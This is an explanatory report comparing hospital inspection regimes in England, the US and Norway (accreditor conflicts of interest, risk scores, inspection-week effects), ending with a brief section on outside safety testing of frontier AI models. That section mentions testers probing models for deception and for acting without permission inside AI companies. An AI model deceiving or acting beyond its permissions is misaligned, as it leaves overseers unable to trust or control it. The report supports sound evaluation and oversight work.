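The CQC trained 2,000 staff to recognise closed cultures and built a data dashboard to identify services at risk. Between April 2021 and January 2022, 56% of its new inspections of learning disability and autism services included out-of-hours visits, according to CQC's *Closed cultures summer 2022 update* (2022). In 2021, whistleblowing enquiries about these services rose by 20% and enforcement action by 25%.

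The ratings changed most sharply. The Durham review reports that the share of inpatient services for people with learning disabilities or autism rated inadequate rose from 4% in 2019 to 13% in 2020. Care is unlikely to have worsened that much in a year, so inspectors using the new methods were probably finding problems they had previously missed. But the pandemic began in 2020, and the rise may partly reflect stricter judgements or a focus on the riskiest services. None of these figures measures whether patients suffered less abuse.

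The CQC's evaluation of its own project found that inspectors were more confident about spotting closed cultures, but they often had "gut feelings" about a service and could not report or act on those feelings. They also thought it vital to go inside services. CQC's later update, *Closed cultures*, says too many abusive and closed cultures persist.

Much of Murphy's advice was not new. In 2011, *Panorama* had exposed abuse at Winterbourne View, a similar hospital in Gloucestershire. The Challenging Behaviour Foundation, a charity, helped family carers join CQC inspections of 150 services the following year and recommended unannounced visits at varied times, including evenings and weekends. By 2024 the CQC was carrying out far fewer inspections of any kind than in previous years, according to a review published by the CQC (2024).

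## Hospital accreditation in the United States, where hospitals pay their inspectors

Most American hospitals choose and pay a private accrediting organisation to inspect them, and the federal government accepts its approval in place of an inspection by the state. In the English cases, the regulators were public bodies and the hospitals had no say in who inspected them.

### Qualifying for Medicare payment

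Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 or older and some younger people with disabilities or kidney failure. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, pays only hospitals that meet its health and safety conditions. A hospital can ask state inspectors to check that it meets them, or it can earn accreditation from an organisation that CMS has approved. CMS "deems" hospitals accredited in this way to have met the conditions.

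CMS approves each accreditor for up to six years at a time. It first checks that the accreditor's standards are at least as strict as Medicare's and reviews its finances, training and inspection process, according to a new federal rule, CMS's *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026). Nine accreditors are approved for various kinds of facility.

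The largest accreditor is the Joint Commission. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) put its market share at more than 80% and reported that about three-quarters of hospital organisations chose to pay for accreditation. Joint Commission inspectors visit every 18 to 36 months. Like other accreditors' inspectors, they watch staff at work but focus more on facilities and procedures than on what happens to patients.

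### The accreditor's fees and its consulting business

An accreditor earns fees only while hospitals keep hiring it. A hospital that finds its inspectors too harsh can move to another accreditor or ask the state to inspect it instead. AI developers that hire their own auditors will similarly be able to switch.

Four of the nine accreditors also sell consulting. Their consultants may stage a mock inspection, review a hospital's policies or help it correct deficiencies. CMS sees a conflict of interest, because the accreditor takes money to help a hospital pass and then decides whether it has passed. The accreditor might overlook problems at a client hospital to make its advice look effective. Some people who wrote to CMS pointed out that an accreditor might also exaggerate problems to sell more advice.

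Accreditors reply that they separate consulting from inspection with "firewalls", which are rules against sharing information between the two. One told CMS that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, had reviewed its firewall and found no concerns. Another argument was that inspectors cannot be biased by consulting work they know nothing about. CMS answered that the bias might enter later, when the accreditor decides whether to accredit the hospital.

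Supporters of consulting also argue that the organisation that wrote the standards is best placed to explain them, and that good advice makes care safer. CMS accepts that advice can help. But a hospital can get advice from a firm that has no part in inspecting it, and five of the nine accreditors operate without selling any.

There is little direct evidence on whether hospitals that buy consulting from their accreditor get easier inspections. When CMS asked for views in 2018, it received 128 comments, which split about evenly on whether such consulting creates a conflict of interest. Those who saw no conflict were mainly accreditors and the facilities that bought their advice. Most of the comments that CMS summarises are arguments about incentives, and none is as strong evidence as the randomised test that researchers ran in India of how pollution auditors are paid.

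Accreditors and hospitals also share people. Hospital executives often sit on the boards of the organisations that accredit their hospitals, and many inspectors have a second job in health care, which helps keep their knowledge current. CMS recently found two inspectors who worked for a facility that their own accreditor was examining. One held an administrative post at a rehabilitation facility, and the accreditor had not told CMS about it.

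### What state inspectors found afterwards

CMS has tested accreditors by sending state inspectors to a sample of the facilities the accreditors have just inspected. These "validation surveys" are supposed to take place within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, according to Plunkett's *2020 Report to Congress*. The state inspectors look for "condition-level" deficiencies, which harm patients' health and safety or substantially limit a facility's ability to give adequate care. The worst of these, classed as "immediate jeopardy", have caused serious injury or death or are likely to.

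The disparity rate is the share of validation surveys in which state inspectors cite at least one condition-level deficiency that the accreditor did not:

disparity rate = surveys with at least one missed condition-level deficiency ÷ all validation surveys.

The table gives the average rates that CMS reported for fiscal year 2019, the last full year before the pandemic.

| Type of facility | Disparity rate, 2019 | Change from 2018, in percentage points |
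|---|---|---|
| Critical access hospitals (small and rural) | 46% | up 5 |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 45% | up 7 |
| Hospitals | 42% | down 5 |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 34% | down 7 |
| Hospices | 19% | up 3 |
| Home health agencies | 8% | down 11 |

More recent figures are scarce. CMS did fewer validation surveys in fiscal 2020 and suspended them in 2021 so that inspectors could concentrate on the most serious threats. According to the rule, the surveys were still suspended in June 2026. CMS says in its *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) that the next report will cover 2022 to 2024.

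A rate of 42% means that accreditors missed at least one serious deficiency in 42% of the surveys compared, not that they missed 42% of serious deficiencies. A survey with one missed deficiency counts as a failure even if the accreditor found several others. The rate also leaves out anything that the accreditor found and the state missed.

Two equally good inspection teams could produce a rate this high. If every hospital had two serious deficiencies, and each team had an independent 60% chance of spotting each one, the chance that the accreditor would miss a given deficiency and the state would find it is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. The chance that this would happen with at least one of the two is 1 − 0.76², or 42%. The disparity rate therefore cannot show that accreditors are worse inspectors than the states. It does suggest that a single inspection by either team often misses something serious.

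The two teams also visit at different times, so their findings can differ because the hospital has changed. A hospital that had enough nurses when the accreditor came might be short of them a month later. But Plunkett reports that the deficiencies accreditors miss are mostly in the physical environment, fire safety, infection control and patients' rights. If state inspectors find a fire door that does not close, it was probably already faulty when the accreditor visited. Faults like this can be dangerous, but they reveal little about whether patients are getting the right treatment, so the disparity rate is a poor guide to how many patients come to harm.

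In 2018 CMS began a pilot that removed the difference in timing. Observers went along with the accreditor's team and scored its work instead of inspecting the hospital again. They did this 30 times in fiscal 2019. CMS then paused the pilot to review it, and began a revised version in fiscal 2024.

### Hospitals that kept their accreditation

An unsafe hospital may also stay accredited after its problems are known. Stephanie Armour wrote about such hospitals in a September 2017 Wall Street Journal article, "Watchdog Awards Hospitals Seal of Approval Even After Problems Emerge". According to CMS, the article questioned how well accreditors inspected and how open they were about it, and pointed to the conflict of interest over consulting. CMS opened an investigation in response.

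Some facilities kept their accreditation after Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, had expelled them over quality and safety. CMS (2026) lists this among its reasons for the new rule. Accreditation is a private certificate, so the accreditor can leave it in place whatever the government decides. A patient who relied on the certificate would not have known that the government considered the facility unfit to treat Medicare or Medicaid patients.

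Less extreme cases are harder to judge. The validation surveys show that serious deficiencies are common, so if accreditors withdrew approval every time they found one, a large share of the country's hospitals could lose Medicare payments, and many patients would have to go elsewhere. Giving a hospital time to correct a problem is reasonable if someone checks that it has. But a patient who sees only that the hospital is accredited cannot tell whether it has no serious deficiencies or several that it has promised to fix.

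### Outcomes at accredited and state-inspected hospitals

Lam and colleagues examined whether patients were less likely to die at accredited hospitals than at unaccredited ones, as one might expect if accreditation made hospitals safer. They used records of 4.2 million Medicare admissions in 2014, for 15 common medical conditions and six types of surgery. Of the 4,400 hospitals in the study, 3,337 were accredited, 2,847 of them by the Joint Commission. State agencies inspected the other 1,063.

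The researchers compared hospitals in the same region and adjusted for patients' age, sex, poverty and other illnesses. They also adjusted for each hospital's size, ownership, teaching status and whether it was rural. The main results were:

| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected | *P* value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% | 0.03 |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.99 |
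| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% | less than 0.001 |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% | 0.75 |
| Patients' rating of their experience, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 | less than 0.001 |

A *P* value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Researchers often call a result significant if its *P* value is below 0.05. Lam and colleagues made four main comparisons, and four independent tests at that level would have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive. They therefore divided the threshold by four, to 0.0125. The *P* value for the difference in deaths from medical conditions was not below 0.0125, and they concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality.

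That conclusion is easy to overstate, because the study does not rule out a benefit large enough to matter a great deal. Accredited hospitals had about four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval of one to eight. But the study does not establish that accreditation caused the difference, because accredited hospitals tend to be larger and richer, and adjustment may not have removed all of that advantage. Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, had expected the better-resourced hospitals to do clearly better, and told the Wall Street Journal that the small size of the difference "really makes you worry" (Advisory Board, 2018).

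The study also compares two kinds of inspection, since state inspectors reviewed the hospitals without accreditation, so it cannot show what would happen without any inspection. Its results don't suggest that patients fare worse where the hospital pays its inspector. Death rates were similar at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and those accredited by its competitors, at 10.1% and 10.3% respectively for medical conditions.

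The Joint Commission rejected the study's conclusions, according to *The Joint Commission responds to study casting doubt on accreditation benefits* (Becker's ASC Review). The surgeon Pellegrini argued in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (2019) that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is meant to improve. He cited a count of 170 published studies with statistical analysis, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification and four were negative.

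Lam and colleagues' results are less favourable to accreditation than most. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* covers 24 studies of patient outcomes from several countries. Fifteen found positive effects, five found none, and no study found that accreditation did harm overall. This count gives a small, weak study the same weight as one with four million admissions, and studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. In some of the studies, hospitals that complied more fully with the standards had lower death rates. Inspectors may therefore learn something about a hospital's safety from how well it complies, even if the certificate does not distinguish hospitals well.

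Pellegrini's point about choosing the right outcomes is a fair defence of accreditation as a way to improve particular procedures. It is a weaker defence of deeming, because the government relies on accreditation as evidence that a hospital is safe for Medicare patients in general.

### Deaths during inspection weeks

*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examines what happens to patients while inspectors are in the hospital. It uses Medicare records from 1,984 hospitals for 2008 to 2012 to compare patients admitted during the week of a Joint Commission inspection with those admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. Because the inspections were unannounced, the two groups should have been much alike, almost as if patients had been assigned to them at random.

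About 7.03% of patients admitted in inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the surrounding weeks, according to Healthcare Dive. *Under Scrutiny*, Miller's account of the study for Harvard Medical School, gives the reduction in risk as 1.5%. This is smaller than the raw figures imply, presumably because it is adjusted for differences between patients. The reduction was nearly 6% at major teaching hospitals. The effect faded soon after the inspectors left.

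The researchers could not trace the improvement to anything the inspectors were checking. Rates of hospital-acquired infection did not change, which suggests that better hand-washing was not the cause. Pressure ulcers and non-fatal cardiac arrests were no rarer either, although preventable complications after surgery fell slightly. Barnett and colleagues suggest that doctors and nurses are more vigilant when someone is watching, but this is a guess, because the patients' records they used do not show what staff did differently. Hospitals may also have had more staff on duty. CMS says that hospitals that know an inspection is coming might, for example, cancel leave and call in extra staff.

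Whatever the cause, the result gives reason to doubt that inspectors see a typical week. An inspector who finds careful, well-staffed wards has evidence that the hospital can provide good care, but much weaker evidence that it usually does. The study does not show how much inspection weeks differ from typical ones. A small change in deaths could come with a large change in what inspectors see, such as tidier corridors and fuller notes, or with hardly any visible change.

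The result also suggests that observation may itself improve care, although a visit every few years adds very little in this way. If a hospital is inspected for one week every three years (156 weeks), a 1.5% reduction in the risk of death during that week lowers the risk over the three years by about 0.01%. Inspections would need lasting effects to do much more, for example by making hospitals fix the problems that inspectors find. Barnett and colleagues' comparison of neighbouring weeks was not designed to detect such effects.

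Healthcare Dive reports an estimate that large teaching hospitals could prevent 3,600 deaths if they were as vigilant all year as they are during inspections. The estimate assumes that staff can stay that alert for months, and that their alertness is what reduced deaths. The Joint Commission welcomed the study and, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient mortality drops during inspections*, urged hospitals to work out what they do differently in inspection weeks and do it all year.

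Hospitals could sometimes anticipate "unannounced" inspections. CMS found that some accreditors gave up to 60 minutes' notice, let hospitals name "blackout" dates or came in the same month of every cycle. Others revealed the date by asking for payment or confirming an address shortly beforehand. If hospitals began preparing in the weeks before a visit, Barnett and colleagues' comparison would understate how much care changes under inspection.

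Hospitals told CMS that they wanted notice of inspections because they needed time to bring in the staff who could answer questions, and because they worried about impostors with false credentials. One commenter argued that 24 hours' notice would be too short to change the outcome of an inspection. CMS replied that a hospital could still clean, adjust its records or bring in more staff in that time. It added that state inspectors gave no notice, that hospitals could check credentials at the door and that nobody had reported impostors at state-inspected facilities.

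### The federal rule of June 2026

CMS proposed stricter rules for accreditors in February 2024 and published the final version on 16 June 2026. They take effect on 16 June 2027.

The proposal would have barred accreditors from selling consulting to a facility before its first inspection, in the 12 months before each later one, or in response to a complaint the accreditor had received about it. The final rule narrows the definition of consulting. According to CMS's summary, quoted in Periop Leader (2026), accreditors may not conduct mock inspections for a facility they accredit if it is awaiting its first inspection or is within 12 months of re-accreditation. They may still sell advice during the first two years of the usual three-year cycle.

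CMS argues that advice given soon after an inspection is more likely to produce lasting improvements than advice given just before the next one. That is plausible, but an accreditor that sells a hospital advice in the first two years after an inspection still has a financial reason to please it in the third. CMS is stricter with outside reviewers of Medicaid insurance plans, who may not review a plan they have accredited privately in the previous three years.

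The final rule also bans advance notice of inspections. It bars inspectors and other employees of an accreditor from taking part in the inspection of a facility if they or their close relatives have an interest in it. CMS had wanted accreditors to send it every inspector's declaration of interests each year. After objections about privacy and paperwork, it decided to require the declarations only on request and when an accreditor applies for approval. Hospitals will still choose and pay their accreditors.

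CMS will also watch accreditors' teams at work, as it did in the pilot. CMS says an accreditor that scores badly will have to submit an improvement plan, which will be public. But the teams will know CMS is scoring them, so they may inspect more thoroughly than usual, just as hospital staff may take more care when inspectors are present. The earlier validation surveys avoided this problem as long as accreditors could not tell which hospitals the state would re-examine.

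## Risk scores, ratings and lost expertise at the Care Quality Commission

After the Mid Staffordshire inquiry, the CQC rebuilt its hospital inspections around expert teams. Until 2013 it usually sent two to five inspectors, many of them generalists, to a trust for two or three days. Beaussier and colleagues report that the CQC had filled staffing gaps with 134 inspectors who lacked "the core competencies to do the job". From late 2013 it sent large teams of specialist inspectors, clinicians and people who had used such services. They asked whether each service was safe, effective, caring, responsive and well led, and rated it outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. The CQC then combined these ratings into a rating for each hospital and one for the whole trust.

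Large teams are expensive, and the CQC had only about 1,400 inspectors for all the services it regulated. It promised to inspect every hospital trust by July 2016, but had to choose which to visit first. After that first round, it planned to concentrate on the trusts that looked risky in its data. It built a tool called Intelligent Monitoring for this purpose.

### How about 150 indicators became one score

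An earlier CQC system had used some 1,400 indicators and was so complicated that, as one official told Beaussier and colleagues, it "had very little traction with inspectors". The management consultants McKinsey helped the CQC to design a simpler one. Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, describe how it worked. The CQC chose about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, reports from whistleblowers, and surveys of patients and staff. It compared each trust's result on each indicator with a target or with the results of other trusts, and gave the trust 0 points for no evidence of risk, 1 for a risk or 2 for an elevated risk. The trust's risk score was

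*R* = total points ÷ (2 × number of indicators that applied to the trust) × 100%.

The CQC sorted trusts into six bands by score. Trusts scoring 7% or above were in the highest-risk band, and those scoring below 2.5% were in the lowest.

Suppose all 150 indicators apply to a trust, so the worst possible total is 300 points. A trust with 12 risks and 5 elevated risks has 22 points and a score of 7.3%, which puts it in the highest-risk band. A trust with elevated risks on three death rates and no other warnings has 6 points and a score of 2%, which puts it in the lowest-risk band, even though three alarming death rates are a better reason for a visit than scattered minor problems.

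Every indicator in the Care Quality Commission's risk score had the same weight. The share of staff vaccinated against flu counted as much as the number of "never events", such as operations on the wrong part of the body. A trust that fell just short of the risk threshold on every indicator would score zero. Most of the data also described whole trusts instead of single hospitals, and was often months old.

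### Tests of the score against inspectors' ratings

Griffiths and colleagues examined 103 inspections of 90 trusts between October 2013 and September 2015, and compared each trust's rating with its last risk score before the visit. They counted the top three bands as high risk and the bottom three as low risk, as the CQC had done.

| | Rated good or outstanding | Rated requires improvement or inadequate | Share rated poorly |
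|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (50 inspections) | 11 | 39 | 78% |
| Low risk (53 inspections) | 10 | 43 | 81% |

The score was right in 49 of 103 cases (47.6%). Inspectors gave poor ratings slightly more often to the trusts the tool had marked as low risk. Predicting a poor rating for every trust would have been right 80% of the time.

The tool was somewhat better at finding the worst trusts. Inspectors rated 6 of the 27 trusts in the highest-risk band inadequate (22%), compared with 7 of the other 76 (9%), though this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). A regulator that visited only the highest-risk band would have missed 7 of the 13 inadequate trusts.

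The CQC may also have used other information to schedule its visits. If that information led it to inspect some trusts early despite their low risk scores, the sample would make the tool look worse than it was. Griffiths and colleagues could not tell whether this had happened.

The tool's indicators might have been sound and only their equal weighting wrong. *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?* (Allen, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) tested this by letting a statistical model choose the weights. The study started with all 156 hospital trusts and the first rating each received. Many trusts lacked data on some indicators, so the main analysis used 57 indicators and 120 trusts.

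When Allen and colleagues fitted the model to all 120 trusts, it matched 72% of the ratings. But some of the weights made no sense, because a worse result on the indicator raised the predicted rating. They then fitted the model to the half of the trusts that the CQC had inspected first, and used it to predict the ratings of the rest. It matched every rating in the first half but only 24% in the second, one percentage point better than chance. Agreement in the second half was 0.01, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A model with 57 adjustable weights can reproduce about 60 past ratings by coincidence, and the coincidences do not recur in new cases. Machine-learning methods did no better.

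Similar indicators were little more useful outside hospitals. *Using quality indicators to predict inspection ratings* (Allen, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) examined 6,860 general practices and found that the indicators had very limited power to predict their ratings.

### Whether the score or the rating was wrong

Neither hospital study shows that the inspectors were right. Allen and colleagues say their result may call into question "the validity of indicators, ratings or both". A good score would not match the ratings if the ratings were unreliable. The score and the rating could also both be accurate but measure different things. For example, the score might reflect a trust's average performance, while the inspectors marked the trust down for one dangerous unit.

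The King's Fund, a health charity, reviewed research on regulation for the CQC. Its review, *Evidence on what works in regulating health and social care* (Fenney, Baylis and colleagues, 2025), cites a study in which CQC inspectors agreed more closely when they judged in groups than when they judged alone. An inspector's professional background had a small effect on the ratings. The closer agreement in groups counts in favour of large teams, but inspectors who agree can all be wrong. The CQC rated Whorlton Hall good while staff there were abusing patients.

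The Healthcare Commission's targeted visits had found more breaches than its random ones, but Fenney and colleagues point out that its inspectors knew which trusts the data had flagged and may have looked harder at those trusts.

Even a very accurate risk score would have been little help in 2013 to 2015, because about four in five trusts received a poor rating. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the CQC might do better to inspect every trust in turn, or to choose at random, even if budget cuts meant longer gaps between visits. The researchers could test the score only because the CQC had promised to inspect every trust. If it had inspected only trusts with high risk scores, nobody would have found out how many of the others were performing badly.

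### Patient feedback as a predictor

Patients' comments predicted ratings better than the official indicators did. Griffiths and Leaver (2017), in *Wisdom of patients*, collected hospital reviews from Facebook and NHS Choices, a government website, and posts from Twitter. They used a computer model to pick out the small share of posts in which patients or their families described care, and to score each from one to five stars. For each of 456 inspections, they averaged all the feedback about the hospital or trust over the previous 90 days and compared the average with the rating that followed.

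Better feedback was associated with better ratings at every level of the scale. If the CQC had inspected only the 80 hospitals with the lowest feedback scores, out of 262, it would have given 70 of them (87.5%) a poor rating, compared with an expected 72% if it had chosen hospitals at random. Selecting the 50 trusts with the lowest scores would have worked about as well, with 86% rated poorly compared with 71% at random. The trusts that Intelligent Monitoring classed as high-risk, by contrast, had been no worse than the average trust.

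The 80 hospitals selected using patient feedback included 14 of the 30 inadequate ones, whereas a random 80 would have included about nine. Patient feedback is useful for deciding where to inspect first, but a hospital with good reviews may still be unsafe.

The result also bears on the dispute over the ratings, because nothing would have predicted them if they had been mostly noise. They evidently reflected something that patients noticed too, although inspectors may have read some of the same reviews.

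The patients in most danger may be the least able to post a review. Few of the patients at Whorlton Hall could have done so. Griffiths and Leaver combined several sources of feedback partly because different people use each one. For example, half of Britain's Twitter users were under 35. If the CQC announced that it would use reviews to choose which hospitals to inspect, some hospitals would presumably start asking satisfied patients to post them.

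### Falls and pressure ulcers around inspections

A regulator might pick the right hospitals, rate them correctly and still leave their patients no safer. In *The effect of external inspections on safety in acute hospitals*, Castro-Avila, Bloor and Thompson (2019) looked for an improvement in two common harms, pressure ulcers and falls that injured a patient. Both harms depend heavily on the quality of nursing, and a change should show up within months. The researchers used figures that staff at each trust collected on one day a month from April 2012 to June 2016.

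In the year from September 2013, the CQC was replacing its old inspection system with a new one. It inspected 66 of the trusts in the study under the new system and 46 under the old, and did not visit the other 38. Castro-Avila and colleagues compared the trend in each inspected group before the CQC announced the visit, between the announcement and the visit, and after the visit. For the uninspected trusts, they compared the trend before and after November 2013, the busiest month for inspections.

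Neither kind of inspection produced a clear benefit. Before trusts had the new kind, their rate of harmful falls was declining by about 2 per 10,000 patients each month. Afterwards, it declined by about 0.4 a month. The monthly decline also shrank at uninspected trusts, from 2.5 to 0.6, so something other than inspection probably caused the slowdown. Trusts may have already made the easiest improvements by then.

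The study has several weaknesses as a test of inspection:

- The uninspected trusts were not free of inspectors for long. Half of them had a visit within about five months of the start or end of the study year, so they may have been preparing for one or responding to one.
- The CQC did not choose trusts at random. Of those that had the new inspections, 27% were in "special measures", a form of intervention for failing trusts, compared with almost none of the others.
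- The trusts counted the harms themselves. If an inspection made staff more careful about recording falls, the figures would hide a real improvement.

*Evaluating the effect of external inspections of the Care Quality Commission* (Castro, 2018), the doctoral thesis behind the study, extended the analysis to seven measures, including deaths, waiting times and staff turnover. Some showed statistically significant changes around inspections, but these were probably too small to matter to patients.

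A regulator may have its largest effect before it visits. Fenney and colleagues, citing a 2018 evaluation of the CQC by the King's Fund and the University of Manchester, say that most compliance comes from organisations that learn what the regulator expects and act on it in advance. The evaluation called this "anticipatory impact". If the evaluation is right, uninspected trusts also benefit because they know they will be inspected, so comparing them with inspected trusts would miss most of what the CQC achieves. This is a reasonable defence of inspection, but it is hard to test in a country where every hospital has the same regulator.

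### What an inspection costs a hospital

Castro also asked three trusts what an inspection had cost them. Their estimates ranged from £169,691 to £418,136. These totals overstate the cost of an inspection because they include the annual fee that every trust pays the CQC, whether or not it is inspected that year. At a medium-sized trust in the north of England, the fee made up £198,000 of the £357,557 total, leaving about £160,000 for the inspection itself.

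| Activity | Cost |
|---|---|
| Preparation that the trust chose to do | £81,460 |
| Preparation that the CQC required, mainly supplying data | £15,412 |
| The visit itself | £13,060 |
| Changes and meetings after the visit | £49,626 |

The trust spent about five times as much on its own preparations as on those the CQC required. The largest item, at £40,032, was a review in which 120 staff checked their own services against clinical standards. This review is a good example of anticipatory impact and might well have made patients safer. The trust also spent £14,500 on the hospital environment, including deep cleaning and painting, though the painting would mostly have changed what the inspectors saw.

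Excluding the fee, the inspection cost the trust less than 0.04% of its annual income. That would be cheap if it prevented even a few serious injuries, but Castro could not calculate whether the money was well spent because she had found no benefit to compare with the cost. The estimates are also rough, because they come from managers' recollections at three trusts, and four others declined to take part.

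### The Norwegian inspections of sepsis care

The best evidence that an inspection can improve treatment comes from Norway. Between April 2016 and March 2017, government inspectors visited 24 hospitals to examine how their emergency departments dealt with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors have to recognise and treat quickly with antibiotics. Husabø, Nilsen and colleagues (2020) planned their study, *Effects of external inspections on sepsis detection and treatment*, together with the inspections, so they could measure care before any visit was announced.

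The study used a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital is inspected, but in random order. Hospitals still waiting for their inspection serve as a comparison for those already inspected. A computer assigned each of six regional inspection teams an eight-week slot in which to visit four hospitals.

Each team had at least four members with medical and legal expertise, including a senior hospital doctor from outside. They read the records of individual patients, then spent two days at the hospital interviewing managers and staff. Every team found substandard care, most often delays in giving antibiotics. The hospital's managers then had to make improvements, and the inspectors reviewed patient records again 8 and 14 months after the visit to see whether treatment had changed.

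The table shows the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio above 1 means that patients were more likely to receive the care after the inspection. The last column shows what each ratio would mean if half of patients had received that care before the inspection.

| Care that patients received | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Share afterwards, if 50% before |
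|---|---|---|
| A doctor's examination within the time set on arrival | 1.28 (1.07 to 1.53) | 56% |
| A full set of vital signs within an hour | 1.78 (1.10 to 2.87) | 64% |
| A blood test for lactate within an hour | 2.75 (1.83 to 4.15) | 73% |
| Adequate observation | 2.20 (1.51 to 3.20) | 69% |
| Antibiotics within an hour | 2.16 (1.83 to 2.55) | 68% |

Deaths within 30 days and the length of hospital stays also fell among the 7,407 patients in the study, but these changes were no longer significant once Husabø and colleagues accounted for the general trend over time. The study therefore shows that treatment was faster after the inspections, but not that the inspections saved lives.

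Husabø and colleagues measured the care that inspectors had examined. Castro-Avila and colleagues looked for a fall in two harms after broad inspections of whole trusts, which might have led a hospital to work on other problems. The Norwegian inspectors checked whether individual patients had received antibiotics within an hour, told the hospital if too many had not, and repeated the check twice. The repeat checks also meant that managers could not satisfy the inspectors with an action plan, the way Mid Staffordshire and Morecambe Bay had satisfied English regulators.

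The study has limits. The people who read the records knew which patients had arrived before the inspection and which after. Every hospital had at least two months' notice, and staff knew what the inspectors would look for, so they may have recorded their work more fully or given sepsis priority over conditions that nobody was checking. The method also depends on a treatment with a clear standard and a recorded time, so it would do little to identify a cruel carer or a group of midwives who cover for one another.

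### The breakdown after 2021

In 2021 the CQC adopted a strategy that relied more on data and less on regular visits. It promised surveillance that was "always on", and it split the inspector's job between inspectors, who would collect evidence on site, and "assessors", who would work remotely and combine information from many sources. From November 2023 the CQC introduced a single assessment framework for every kind of service, from hospitals to home care, along with a new computer system and a staff reorganisation. It made all these changes at once and had no capacity left for the trials it had planned.

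The result was bad enough to prompt several reviews. In 2024 Penny Dash examined the CQC for the government. Mike Richards, who had been its first chief inspector of hospitals, examined the new framework for the CQC itself. Fenney and colleagues summarise what the two reviews and other research found:

- The CQC had fallen behind in keeping ratings up to date and was slow to respond to signs of danger.
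- Some inspectors knew too little about the services they inspected, and providers did not take them seriously.
- Providers found the framework hard to understand and did not know what the CQC expected of them.
- The computer system made it difficult to collect information about risks and to use it in inspections.

The CQC was by then carrying out far fewer inspections than before, and some of those it did complete had not produced a published rating because the assessments were stuck in its computer system. Finishing these assessments was one of its most urgent tasks in 2025. Until it did, the public had only the previous rating, if there was one. The CQC also had a backlog of warnings about services and another of providers waiting to register.

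The loss of expertise repeated a mistake that the CQC had corrected in 2013. Richards found that some senior staff had come to see inspection as a generic skill that a trained person could apply to any service. That view has some merit. An outsider may question habits that a former nurse or surgeon takes for granted, and a specialist may be too sympathetic to old colleagues. Generalists are also easier to recruit and move around, which matters when qualified people are scarce, as they are now in AI auditing.

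Fenney and colleagues accept that inspectors can get too close to the people they inspect, but reject generalist inspectors as the solution. They argue that a team needs people who know the service, people who know how to regulate and people who can get others to talk frankly, though one person need not have all three skills. A team that only knows how to regulate can confirm that a hospital has a policy on monitoring babies during labour, but may not notice that the midwives are misreading the monitors.

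The CQC also lost knowledge of individual providers. Previously, each inspector had followed a portfolio of services for years, so they could tell whether a new complaint fitted an old pattern. Under the new arrangements nobody had that job. Similarly, when the Dutch health inspectorate moved risk assessment from local teams to national ones, it found that the local inspectors' informal knowledge had been essential to interpreting the data. A Dutch expert told the King's Fund that one person should keep track of each provider, but only for a limited time, to avoid growing too close to it.

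### Rebuilding the regulator

By the time the King's Fund published its review in December 2025, the CQC had a largely new board and executive team. It was reversing the split between inspectors and assessors and writing descriptions of what each rating should mean in each kind of service. It also regarded appointing chief inspectors for hospitals, mental health, primary care and social care as a way to recover its reputation.

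The weaknesses in its risk data may be harder to fix. The CQC has replaced Intelligent Monitoring with CQC Insight, but Fenney and colleagues report that, outside primary care, its approach to analysis has changed little since 2017. They found no published test of whether the new system can predict anything. The CQC could run one fairly cheaply by sending some teams to hospitals chosen at random, including ones that look safe. Hampton's 2005 review argued for risk-based inspection but also recommended that regulators always keep a small number of random visits.

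Fenney and colleagues also urged the CQC to test its next model properly before introducing it nationally. They distinguish a trial from a staged rollout, which leaves no time to learn from one stage before the next begins. The King's Fund has proposed a two-year evaluation of the new model. The terms of the evaluation were still under discussion in 2025, so full results are unlikely before the second half of 2027.

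## How outsiders test frontier AI models, and what has been missed

Outsiders scrutinize frontier AI developers mostly by testing individual models shortly before release. The developer usually decides who tests the model, how long they have and what they may see. Testers can ask a model the same question a thousand times, an advantage hospital inspectors don't have. But most testers learn little about the company that built the model.

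### Who does the testing

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had much less. Among the non-profits, METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20.

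Each organisation tends to specialise. Apollo looks mainly for deception, and another non-profit, SecureBio, assesses biological risks. In 2026, METR has mostly studied whether models can speed up AI research or act without permission inside the companies that build them. The UK institute tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 on a simulated computer network.

Outside testing varies by developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have regular arrangements with outside testers. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing without naming the testers, and Meta, Mistral and xAI had been less consistent when Brundage and colleagues wrote. They knew of no Chinese model that outsiders had tested before its release.

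Developers still do most of the testing themselves. They publish the results in a "system card", a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the company ran the majority of the evaluations in-house. (Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is only for vetted users.)

### Access and time

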